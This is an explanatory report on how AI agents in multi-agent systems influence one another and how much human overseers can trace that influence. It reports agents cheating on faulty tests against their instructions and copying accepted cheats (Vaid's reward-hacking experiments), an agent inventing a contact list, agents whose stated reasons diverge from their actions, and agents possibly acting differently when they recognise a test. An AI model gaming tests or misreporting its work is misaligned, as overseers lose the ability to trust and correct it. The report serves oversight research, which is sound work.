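# How AI agents influence one another, and what human overseers can see of it

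## Agents, channels and overseers: the background

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that use one another's outputs as inputs. Companies use such systems to write software, search the web and answer customers, and in September 2026 OpenAI used one to settle a famous problem in mathematics. What a system produces depends partly on its models and partly on how information passes between the agents, including whose summary the others read, which note stays in a shared file and which early guess the others build on. The people responsible for the system therefore have to watch what passes between the agents as well as the agents themselves. Research on how much of the effect of these exchanges they can see, and whether they can see it early enough to step in, is new and unsettled.

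### What an agent is

In this report, an agent is a language model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools and memory. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software that carries out actions for it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the repeated steps as a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the result, and repeats. They don't count a system without this loop as an agent, which excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

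An agent booking a flight might search for fares, find that the cheapest one leaves from the wrong airport, and search again. The surrounding software turns the model's text into a real query and the answer back into text the model can use.

That text goes into the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in when it produces its next output. Context windows have become large. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found*. That is the length of several long novels. A working agent's window holds the developer's and user's instructions, the agent's earlier plans, the files it has opened, the results from its tools and any messages from other agents.

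The model's internal parameters normally stay fixed during a task, while the content of the window changes from one step to the next. Apart from some randomness in how the model picks its words, that content determines what the agent does next. A user's instruction, a web page and a note from another agent all enter the window as text. Developers mark which is which and train models to treat them differently, but the separation is imperfect. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a request. An agent with permission to pay invoices may therefore pay one because an agent without that permission asked it to.

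Agents tend to lose track of earlier material and drift from the task as their context windows fill up. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes this as a weakness of having one agent plan and carry out a long job in a single window. It is one reason engineers divide the work among several agents, each with its own window.

### Four kinds of channel

The agents in a multi-agent system can all be copies of the same model with the same instructions. An operator can start three hundred copies, and each counts as a separate agent because it has its own context window and soon its own history. One agent almost always affects another by changing what enters the other's context window. A channel is any route by which it can do this.

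*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) is a method for detecting attacks that spread between agents. It tracks four channels: communication, shared memory, tool outputs, and what the researchers call execution-level behaviour. The first three apply directly to ordinary office systems. A more familiar category to use in place of the fourth is changes to the agents' shared environment.

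Agents influence one another most obviously through the messages they send. A message can also affect the receiver through what it leaves out. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney and two nights in a hotel, but doesn't give the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

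Shared memory lets an agent influence others long after it has stopped running. Suppose an agent at a dental practice writes in a shared notes file that a patient prefers mornings. Months later, a different agent reads the note and offers her only morning appointments.

The origin of a tool result is harder to see. Suppose one agent updates a shop's stock database, and another then looks up an item for a customer and gets back a zero. The result doesn't show that an agent entered the zero, or why.

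Agents can also influence one another by changing a shared environment. For example, a coding agent renames a function in a codebase, which breaks a second agent's program, and the second agent spends its next hour on repairs. The second agent will probably learn of the change through a tool result, so the categories overlap. A message board that many agents read and post to, such as the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, is likewise both messaging and shared memory. The classification matters little, as long as nobody overlooks the less noticeable channels.

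Reid and colleagues describe a case where an error began in a message but persisted mainly because of a file name. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the project AI Digest, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, until a human stopped them. Someone reading only the chat would have seen that the agents were oddly sure the list existed, but would have struggled to find out why.

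### One coordinator or many peers

Designers can connect agents in two ways. In the first, one agent splits up the task, hands out the pieces and collects the results. In the second, the agents communicate with each other directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers both. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* explains that "subagents" work in their own context windows and report back only to the session that started them, while members of an "agent team" message each other and can share a list of tasks. The team still has a lead that assigns work, so in practice it combines the two designs. Anthropic labels the teams experimental and leaves them off by default.

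The difference affects how many routes an overseer has to watch. If a coordinator directs *n* agents that talk only to it, there are 2*n* routes, one to each agent and one from it. If *n* agents can all message one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1) routes. For 300 agents, that means 600 routes in the first design and 89,700 in the second. Most of the 89,700 may never carry a message, but an overseer doesn't know in advance which ones will.

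A coordinator makes the routes between agents easy to list, but information can still be lost along them. In Moonshot AI's product *Agent Swarm*, one coordinating agent directs up to 300 others through as many as 4,000 steps. Each of the others keeps its own notes and passes up only its key conclusions, which saves space in the coordinator's context window. As a result, the coordinator, and a person who reads only the coordinator's log, may get a conclusion without its caveats.

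A script can take the coordinator's place. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a project in which a scripted workflow had hundreds of agents translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another, with two reviewers on each file. A person can read the script before it runs to see the order of work, but the script doesn't fix what the agents write to each other.

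Designers can also close a channel. Claude Code can give each session its own copy of the files, so parallel sessions never edit the same ones. Agent teams lack this separation, and Anthropic advises users to assign each member different files.

### How large the systems are

The largest group of communicating agents with a published size is probably the one that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group had about 10,000 agents running at the same time, each able to communicate within the group. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and work on this one problem took 2.7 million messages. Reading one message per second without sleeping, a person would need about a month to read them all. Ideas could also pass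 between agents that had never exchanged a message, because OpenAI's researchers used Codex, another of the company's AI tools, to condense the most useful insights from each group and then prompted groups with the results.

Ordinary companies have many agents and few deliberate connections between them. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported in March 2026 that the company could see more than 500,000 agents in use internally, though this figure doesn't show how many were linked. According to the same announcement, the agents gave employees about 65,000 responses a day, far fewer than one per agent, so many were probably idle on any given day. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in several industries, found that in mid-2026 companies still rarely connected their agents on purpose, outside of programming. But agents working for different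 employees do come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a firm can end up with a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

### Who owns the agents

Who owns the agents largely determines who is allowed to observe them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations bring their agents to a common platform, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules, but each controls only its own agents. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no one in charge.

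An owner that runs all the agents can, in principle, collect and compare their records. On a shared platform, a company has only its own side of a conversation and must ask the other party for the rest. The other party may be a competitor or supplier with good commercial reasons to refuse. On the open internet, the company may not even know whether the other party is an agent.

Companies can also misjudge which situation they are in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers and suppliers expands to include an outside agent as soon as one of them starts using an agent to reply. The company does not control that agent and cannot inspect it, and may not know it is there.

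### Traces and the people who read them

All of this is based on the trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning text, messages and actions. Reasoning text is what the model writes for itself while working toward an answer. A trace of the flight-booking agent would contain, in order, the request, the plan, each search with its results, and the final purchase.

Reid and colleagues want traces to include handoffs between agents and intermediate results, and they want every running copy of an agent to have its own identity in the log. Otherwise, the actions of twenty copies look like the work of one agent. They also suggest recording what an agent inferred from a message next to the message itself, which in the Sydney case would have exposed the imaginary executive. A trace contains only what someone set the software to record, so it can omit the step that determined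 a decision.

Overseers are the people or teams responsible for noticing and correcting what a system does. Developers build the models and the software around them. They can change how an agent works, but they often don't see what it does at a particular customer's site. Operators, the organisations that run the agents, usually hold the traces and can stop an agent that misbehaves. Auditors independently check the operator's account, but they depend on the records they get. Regulators write rules on what records operators must keep and disclose, and tend to get involved after something has gone wrong.

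Even the operator, who is closest to the agents, can't read everything. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) describes how Microsoft divides oversight among AI administrators, identity administrators, and teams for security, compliance and governance. With hundreds of thousands of agents, manual review is impractical, so the administrators use dashboards and automatic rules to choose which agents deserve attention, based on their permissions, connections to other software and patterns of use. The company's registry lists each agent's owner, source platform, lifecycle stage and intended users, but these details don't show which other agents it affects.

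### A purchasing team of five agents

An invented example shows what people can miss when they check agents one at a time. A bicycle manufacturer needs 30,000 brake cables by March and lets five agents that share a notes file choose the supplier.

The search agent finds a firm named Northgate Cables, which has no factory and has never supplied anyone. It writes in the notes that Northgate supplies two large bicycle makers, without mentioning that this claim came from Northgate's own website. The vetting agent, whose instructions are to look for debts and lawsuits, searches the public records and writes "no adverse findings". Northgate is eleven weeks old, so there was hardly anything to find. The pricing agent sees that Northgate's quote is a fifth below all the others. A price that low might be a warning, but the notes list big customers and a clean check, so the agent records the quote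 as good value. The capacity agent, which has to judge whether Northgate can deliver on time, reasons that a firm already supplying two large makers can manage 30,000 cables, and marks capacity as adequate. The approval agent then places the order, because the company's rule is to approve a supplier when vetting, price and capacity all come out favourable.

A manager who reads any one of the five logs will see an agent doing its job reasonably well with the information it had. The rule requiring three favourable judgements offers less protection than it appears to, because the price and capacity judgements both relied on the same unchecked sentence from a website, and the vetting result reflected how little there was to check. To discover this, the manager would have to trace that sentence through the logs and consider what each agent would have concluded without it.

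Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and they argue that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. That seems a little too pessimistic in the purchasing team's case. No single agent is clearly to blame, but a person with all five traces could follow the sentence's path through the system. Venkatesh and colleagues similarly observe that in an attack, each agent can look harmless while the system as a whole heads for failure. Northgate's website was dishonest, but nobody attacked the agents, and a careless sentence would have done the same damage.

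An invented case can't show how common this is, but Reid and colleagues report an empirical finding that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. This category includes agents withholding information, failing to ask for clarification, and acting in ways that don't match their own stated reasoning. A careful reader could catch the last of these in a single log.

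## What legibility of influence means, and how it differs from explaining the models

With all five of the purchasing agents' logs, a manager could trace the false claim about Northgate back to the firm's own website. She can stop the order if she does this on the morning before it, but by March she can only explain to her colleagues why there are no brake cables.

Legibility of influence is the degree to which an overseer can correctly tell, in time to act, who affected whom, through which channel and with what result. It depends on the system, the overseer, the question and the deadline. The purchasing team is more legible to an engineer who knows how to search logs than to a manager who doesn't. The manager may find it easy to tell which agents opened the note about Northgate, but very hard to tell whether the capacity agent would have approved the firm without it. If she has ten minutes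 instead of a week, she may be unable to answer either question.

The word "correctly" is a strict requirement, because people can be confident in a wrong account of what happened. To measure legibility, a researcher could ask overseers questions about a system for which the true answers are known, and count how many they answer correctly before the deadline. The researcher would have to subtract the number they would get right by guessing, since someone who always blames the coordinator will sometimes be right. The true answers are hard to establish, because they depend on what an agent would have done if it had never seen a particular message.

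### Four neighbouring terms

Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, define three terms that people often use loosely. Something is transparent to an observer to the degree that the observer can access the relevant information about it. It is interpretable to the degree that this information reduces the observer's uncertainty or improves their predictions about it. Explainability is the availability of reasons, and an explanation is a communication meant to make something understandable to another party. They count an explanation as useful if it is truthful and leaves the listener better at drawing conclusions. In their account, transparency makes it possible to audit decisions, which means tracing, inspecting and verifying them.

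The purchasing team can meet all four standards and still mislead its manager. The logs are open to her, so the team is transparent. She can reconstruct and check every step, so it is auditable. The approval agent can truthfully say that it approved the supplier because the judgements on vetting, price and capacity were all favourable, so its decision is explainable. After a few orders she can predict that it will approve any supplier with three favourable judgements, so it is interpretable. She can know all of this and still not notice that two of the three judgements came from the same sentence, because she has to look at what passed between the agents to find that out.

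In guidance on agents, "legibility" on its own also means whether operators, users and others affected can understand an agent's plans, tool choices and reasoning steps. In that usage, an agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct what it did, and legible if they can also make sense of it. The same distinction applies to influence. OpenAI could keep a perfect log of the 2.7 million messages that its agents exchanged about the Navier–Stokes problem, and a reader might still not know which ones mattered. But legibility of influence is narrower, because it concerns only the effects that agents have on one another. An overseer can understand those effects without knowing why a model responds to a message as it does.

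It also matters who sees the information. Woodgate and colleagues cite a traffic model in which all the drivers in a queue learn of an extra road, many switch to it, and everyone can end up waiting longer. Something similar happened when Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Teams shared a file that listed each member's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Such a file would be useful to an auditor, but among the agents who saw an accepted cheat in it, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Operators should therefore sometimes give a record to overseers without giving it to the agents.

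### Reading a robot's hand

The technical use of "legible" for behaviour comes from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that legible movement and predictable movement can conflict, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) extended the work. Suppose a robot clearing a table with a person reaches for a green object near a red one. The movement is predictable if the person, knowing that the robot is reaching for the green object, would expect it. It is legible if it "enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal".

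Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer as someone who expects efficient movement and updates by Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | movement so far) ∝ *P*(movement so far | goal) × *P*(goal)

The probability of a movement under a given goal falls exponentially with the waste in it as a way of reaching that goal. If only distance counts as waste, and the two objects are equally likely and equally far away at the start, the odds of green against red are *e* raised to the power (remaining distance to red − remaining distance to green).

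If both objects are ten units from the hand and 30 degrees apart, moving the hand three units straight toward the green object leaves it 7 units from green and about 7.55 from red, and the observer gives green a probability of 63%. If the hand instead swings out by 45 degrees, to the side away from the red object, after three units it is 8.16 from green and 9.67 from red, and the observer gives green 82%. The detour makes the movement more legible but less predictable, because the whole reach is about 12% longer. But in tests with people, Dragan and Srinivasa found that too much exaggeration confused participants and made them less confident.

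This research supplies much of the definition of legibility of influence: an observer, a correct answer, and credit for reaching it early. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicability?* that legibility is most useful while the action is still going on, because the final state often reveals the goal. They add that legibility depends on the observer's picture of the agent and on how much the observer can compute. Almost all the work they reviewed assumed a perfectly rational observer, which poorly describes an administrator monitoring thousands of agents on a dashboard.

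The robot, however, has one goal, and its designers want the person to guess it. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) applied the idea to teams. In one of its games, two software agents had to meet at each piece of food to pick it up, and only the leader knew which piece came next. Teams generally did at least as well when the leader moved legibly as when it took the most efficient route. But the observer who benefited was the other agent. Agents can become easier for one another to read but harder for people to read when they use compressed signals and private conventions to coordinate efficiently. Reid and colleagues call this "legibility collapse". They leave open whether people need to follow every action or whether tools that interpret the trace would be enough.

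### Reading a country

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" a more uncomfortable meaning in his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), and restated the argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). A road in Connecticut joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each town names it for where it goes. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher can't rely on a name that several roads share, so the state calls this one Route 77. A stranger can now find the road, but nobody can tell from the new name where it leads.

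The losses can be much larger. In the 18th century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to measure forests by the timber they would yield. They planted new forests that were easier to measure, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields were good for nearly a century, until the soil ran down. The uniform stands were also far more vulnerable to storms and disease. Measurement can also change behaviour directly. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them, and their health suffered for generations.

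An influence graph, like the name Route 77, is useful to outsiders but leaves things out. It turns a message into an arrow with a number on it, which someone who doesn't know the agents can follow, but it omits what the message said. Another danger, suggested by the forests, is that operators may redesign a system to make its graph simpler. If agents can talk only to a coordinator, they are easier to watch, but no agent can directly correct another's mistake. And if a company penalised teams of agents whose graph showed heavy reliance on one source, developers would have a reason to make the reliance harder to detect. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound also describes how an outsider in an unreadable place depends on a local guide, who can mislead him. Overseers often depend in the same way on a summary written by one of the agents.

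The economist Brad DeLong replied to Scott in Cato Unbound's *perhaps sometimes* (2010) with a case from the late Roman Empire. The landlord Flavius Apion kept private soldiers who beat up tenants when they displeased him. The emperor Justinian disapproved of private forces, but Apion also headed his bureaucracy. Because the countryside was largely illegible to Justinian, the tenants were left in Apion's power. The same seems true of agents. In a system that nobody can read, some agents will still have far more influence than others, and no one will have chosen which. Scott's practical warning that whoever draws the map decides what to leave out also applies to agents, though the villagers' right to resist surveillance hardly extends to a company's own software.

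### Two thought experiments

Suppose a hundred agents are numbered in a line, and each adopts a new file format if the two agents whose work it reads both use it. This rule completely explains each agent's behavior. Agents 1 and 2 start with the new format. If every later agent reads the two agents just before it, agent 3 adopts the format, then agent 4, and so on until all hundred have it. If every later agent instead reads the agents one and three places before it, the format doesn't spread. Agent 3 has only one adopter to read, so it doesn't switch. Agent 4 reads agent 1, which has the format, and agent 3, which doesn't, so it doesn't switch either, and neither does any agent after it.

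Someone who knew the rule could calculate both outcomes, but they would also need the list of who reads whom, which is part of the record of influence. If language models replaced the one-sentence rule, calculating the outcomes would be roughly the same as running the system.

Suppose the bicycle manufacturer's manager has a perfect influence graph of the purchasing team, with the right strength on every arrow, but knows nothing about the models and hasn't read any of the messages. She sees that the search agent's note moved the pricing and capacity agents toward approval. She would see the same arrows if Northgate had been a sound firm with two large customers and the note had been true, so she can't tell from the graph whether she should step in, although it shows her where she could.

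The arrows in an influence graph may also change over time. When Vaid showed agents a cheat marked as accepted, 96% copied it. The share fell to 68% when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A graph based on last week's messages can therefore be wrong about how agents influence one another today.

### The argument for settling for less

Nobody can fully explain a large language model, so it would be convenient if overseers didn't have to. The argument that they don't has three premises:

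1. Some failures are properties of the interaction between agents, and explaining each model separately would not reveal them.
2. Overseers can observe interaction without opening the models.
3. Knowing who moves whom is enough to intervene.

If all three hold, overseers can deal with this class of failures without a full explanation of any model.

Some failures arise from how agents interact. In Vaid's first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. The same model, under the same rule against cheating, nearly always cheated once the team's file contained an accepted cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, likewise describes collusion and cascading failures as "population-level phenomena".

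A sceptic can answer that Vaid's result is about one model and its input. An agent cheats when it reads a file in which a cheat has been accepted, and a tester could plant that file with no other agent around. Some of Vaid's results support this. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

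I think the sceptic is right that susceptibility is a property of the model, and that better models would help. But a tester has to know which files to plant, and in a running system the other agents write those files. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures like this require both a susceptible model and something that triggers it, and explaining the model accounts only for the susceptibility.

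Within one organisation, the operator can record most of what passes between agents, and these records can be more reliable than the agents' own accounts. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that agents moved toward their partners' choices about as much as humans did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs. The agents' statements about who was responsible had little connection with how they had compromised. Comparing overall outcomes or giving the agents a questionnaire would have missed the difference from human pairs. Jeremiah Bohr therefore wants overseers to watch the interactions as they happen.

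Making influence legible is difficult because much of an interaction may take place on someone else's computers. A2A, a protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to one another, deliberately doesn't require them to share their internal workings. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) considers this attractive for companies, which keep control over how they build their agents, but asks how anyone can diagnose a coordination failure when the task's state isn't informative enough. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, sets the higher standard that each owner should be able to verify independently what happened, who decided what, and on what causal basis. Agents may also influence one another in ways that no one reading their messages would notice.

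A complete set of messages doesn't show whether one agent influenced another. Two agents may agree because one persuaded the other, or because they run on the same model and would have reached the same answer anyway. An overseer can often tell these cases apart by removing the message and running the receiving agent again, without access to the model's internals. Inside one organisation, then, an overseer who can run tests as well as watch can identify influence fairly well without explaining the model. Between organisations, this depends on what the other side agrees to share.

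The weakest premise is that seeing influence tells an overseer enough to intervene, because healthy agreement and harmful agreement can have the same influence graph. In half of Vaid's large networks, honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds, 12% of agents in those networks were cheating, compared with 30% where the honest agents stayed silent. The warnings worked through influence, as the cheats did. An overseer who saw only that something was spreading, and cut the links between agents to stop it, would probably have cut off the warnings too.

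The obvious fix is to let the overseer read the messages, which still doesn't require looking inside a model. Much of the argument then holds, though people still can't read millions of messages. Reading them also doesn't guarantee that the overseer will choose a remedy that works. Most people who found a cheat in a shared file would reject it. In one experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer do this, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats went on to cheat.

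The placement of a correction also seems to matter. When an honest agent left a note above its own code in the shared file, copying hardly changed, going from 81 of 84 agents to 78. In a separate experiment, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. These numbers would have been hard to predict from a graph or from the text of the messages. Vaid got them by trying the alternatives, without having to look inside a model.

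Vaid looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity. The probe measured how closely the model's state resembled its state after being told that cheating was permitted, on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having been told. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the result only weakly supports the idea that agents take acceptance as permission. The experiments that changed only the label support it much more strongly.

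In this case, testing from outside was more informative than examining the model's internals. That result may not generalise far, because Vaid could run the same situation thousands of times, with one kind of task and a known cheat. An overseer may face a message of a kind nobody has tried, or an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a first mistake may do serious harm. Knowledge of the model's internals could help a great deal in those cases, if it were available. For more ordinary failures of interaction, overseers can do without a full explanation of the models if they can read the relevant messages and test their remedies.

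### What different questions require

The table applies this to the purchasing team and lists the minimum the manager would need to answer each question. A record of influence here includes the results of rerunning an agent without a given message.

| Question | Least that is needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents opened the note about Northgate? | Record of influence | The logs list what entered each agent's context window. |
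| Did the note change the capacity agent's judgement? | Record of influence | The manager can compare runs with and without the note. |
| Do the three favourable judgements have separate sources? | Record of influence | Two of the arrows start at the same note. |
| Which agent should she pause to stop the note from spreading? | Record of influence | She needs to know who passes it on, and to whom. |
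| Is the agents' agreement justified? | Content of messages | A true note and a false one can produce the same arrows. |
| Is the message that is spreading an error, or a warning about one? | Content of messages | Both spread through influence. |
| Will a correction work, and where should she put it? | Content of messages, plus trial runs | In Vaid's experiments, a chat warning worked and a note in the shared file hardly did. |
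| Is the pricing agent's stated reason its real one? | Model internals, for a full answer | Trial runs can rule out some reasons, but written reasoning can omit the actual cause. |
| How will the agents respond to a kind of message that nobody has tried? | Model internals | Measured influence covers only the messages that someone has measured. |
| Would an agent behave differently if it recognised a test? | Model internals | The trial runs themselves might give the test away. |

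## Influence: measuring what one agent does to another

Suppose the bicycle manufacturer's manager runs the capacity agent a hundred times with the note about Northgate in its context window and a hundred times without it. If the agent approves the firm in 90 runs with the note and 30 runs without, the note raised the chance of approval by 60 percentage points. Influence in this sense is the difference between what an agent does with another agent's output and what it would have done without it:

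influence of message *m* on action *a* = *P*(*a* | agent receives *m*) − *P*(*a* | agent does not receive *m*)

Everything else in the context window has to stay the same. The manager needs many runs because two single runs could differ by chance.

"Without it" can mean several things. The manager could delete the note, replace it with an unrelated one, or replace it with a correct one stating that Northgate has no known customers, and each choice would give a different number. A message also usually gives the receiver another turn, and models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, where three copies of a model debated 2,400 questions. In the control condition, the copies went through the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, debate looked clearly better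 than the control, but mainly because the model's answers got worse when it reconsidered them alone. Compared with a vote on the copies' first answers, debate gained half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

### Prediction without influence

Rerunning agents costs money, and an overseer can't rerun agents that belong to another company. The logs may still show that one agent's output helps to predict another's, but Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, warn against treating this as influence. Predictive transfer is how much an observer learns about one thing's next state by knowing the state of another, while causal effect is how much that next state would change if someone altered the other thing.

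The standard measure of predictive transfer is transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* in 2000. For a source J and a receiver I, it is

*T*(J→I) = Σ *p*(*i*′, *i*, *j*) log₂ [ *p*(*i*′ | *i*, *j*) / *p*(*i*′ | *i*) ]

Here *i*′ is I's next step, *i* is I's own recent history, *j* is J's recent history, and the sum runs over all combinations of the three. The fraction compares a prediction of I's next step that uses both histories with one that uses only I's own. If J's history adds nothing to the prediction, the two predictions are equal, so the logarithm and the transfer entropy are both zero.

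A common cause can produce high transfer entropy between agents that have no contact. Suppose head office posts an instruction every morning to order from supplier A or supplier B, choosing at random. Agent J reads it at nine and agent I at ten, and both obey. An observer who knows only I's past orders has a 50% chance of guessing its next one, but an observer who also knows J's order that morning can predict it with certainty. Every term in the sum then contains log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so the transfer entropy from J to I is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, even though switching J off would not change what I orders.

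An observer who knows about the instruction can add it to both predictions, which makes both certain and reduces the transfer entropy to zero. Schreiber recommended this correction for known common causes, but he also saw its limits. In recordings of a sleeping patient, he found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but noted that an external trigger could have been driving both.

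Agents built on the same model share a cause that is much harder to include in the formula. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started at the same moment to build a game. Eighteen of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". If they had started a minute apart, an observer who didn't know they ran on one model might have thought the first agent had influenced the others.

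Transfer entropy can also miss influence that exists. Lizier and Prokopenko computed it for cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule from their neighbours' states. Where the cells repeated a regular pattern, it was close to zero because each cell's past already predicted its future, even though changing a neighbour would have changed the cell. By the same logic, a coordinator that sends identical instructions every day would score close to zero, even if different instructions would greatly change what its agents do.

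Researchers already apply transfer entropy to agents. The attack detector by Venkatesh and colleagues calculates a form of it for each pair of agents and each channel. They call the result "causal influence", which they define as "directed, history-conditioned predictive dependence". Such dependence may be enough to raise an alarm, but it doesn't establish who caused what. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends transfer entropy to conversations. It uses a language model to estimate how likely a person's next post is with and without another person's recent posts, keeping everyone else's posts in both cases. This controls for some common causes. But the method withholds the posts only from the model, after the person replying has already read them.

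### A judge and a dissenting peer

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) intervened directly, using two rounds. In the first, two agents separately gave a text one of two labels and briefly explained their choice. In the second, one agent, the judge, saw the text again with its own label and explanation, plus the opposite label and explanation from the other agent, its peer, and then gave a final label. The agents also swapped roles, so each served as judge and peer on the same texts.

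The researchers repeated each round ten times and used the share of answers with a given label to estimate the probability of that label. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The tasks were to detect sarcasm, to tell positive from negative sentiment, and to answer yes-or-no questions that need common sense. The three tasks covered nearly 239,000 texts in total.

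For each label *y*, the shift is

Δ(*y*) = *P*(judge chooses *y* after the peer argues for *y*) − *P*(judge chooses *y* alone)

The influence score for that text is the sum of the positive shifts toward the two labels. It runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the judge always chooses the label its peer argued for). A negative shift is a backfire, where the judge becomes less likely to choose that label. The researchers tally backfires separately.

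In an invented example, a judge labels three suppliers "safe" or "risky". When working alone, the judge and its peer each gave every supplier both labels at least once. Each supplier therefore appears twice, so that the experimenter can test the peer's arguments for each label.

| Supplier | Peer argues for | Judge chooses it alone | Judge chooses it after the peer's argument | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
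| Adler | risky | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +0.7 |
| Adler | safe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Brandt | risky | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −0.3 |
| Brandt | safe | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Corvo | risky | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +0.4 |
| Corvo | safe | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +0.3 |

The influence scores are 0.9 for Adler, 0.2 for Brandt and 0.7 for Corvo, for an average of 0.6. One of the six comparisons backfired, with a score of −0.3. If the experimenter had averaged all the shifts together, the result would have been 0.5 and the backfire would have been hidden.

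In the real experiment, most scores exceeded 0.5 and many exceeded 0.75. Laustsen and colleagues call a model's average score as a judge its susceptibility, and its average score as a peer its persuasiveness. Susceptibility varied more than persuasiveness across models and tasks, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10 respectively. Knowing which model receives a message is therefore more useful for predicting whether it will change a decision than knowing which model sent it.

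Models that answered consistently when alone were often easily swayed by other agents. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten tries for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet its susceptibility on that task was 0.89. Across models and tasks, more consistent models tended to be more susceptible (a rank correlation of 0.61). This is likely because a model can be consistent by defaulting to one guess. Gemma 27B favored one of the two labels, giving it on every try to 92% of the sarcasm texts, although people had split the texts about evenly between the two. An operator who tests agents alone and picks the most consistent ones may therefore be picking those most easily swayed.

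About 15% of interactions backfired on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment. It's unclear how many of these were reactions to the peer, because in the second round the judge also sees its own earlier answer. With the supplier Brandt, the judge sees one of its own "safe" answers when the peer argues for "risky", and it might have chosen "risky" only one time in ten even if the peer had said nothing. In that case the −0.3 would reflect the judge's tendency to repeat itself.

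One of the researchers' own checks suggests this matters. When they removed the judge's earlier answer, the influence of Llama 70B on Qwen 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76, and the backfire score shrank from −0.58 to −0.03. The same change hardly affected the results when Llama 70B was the judge. A control like the one Batra and colleagues used, with the judge's own answer but no peer, would separate the two effects. The published averages also give equal weight to every pattern of first-round answers, however rare, so they don't describe a typical exchange.

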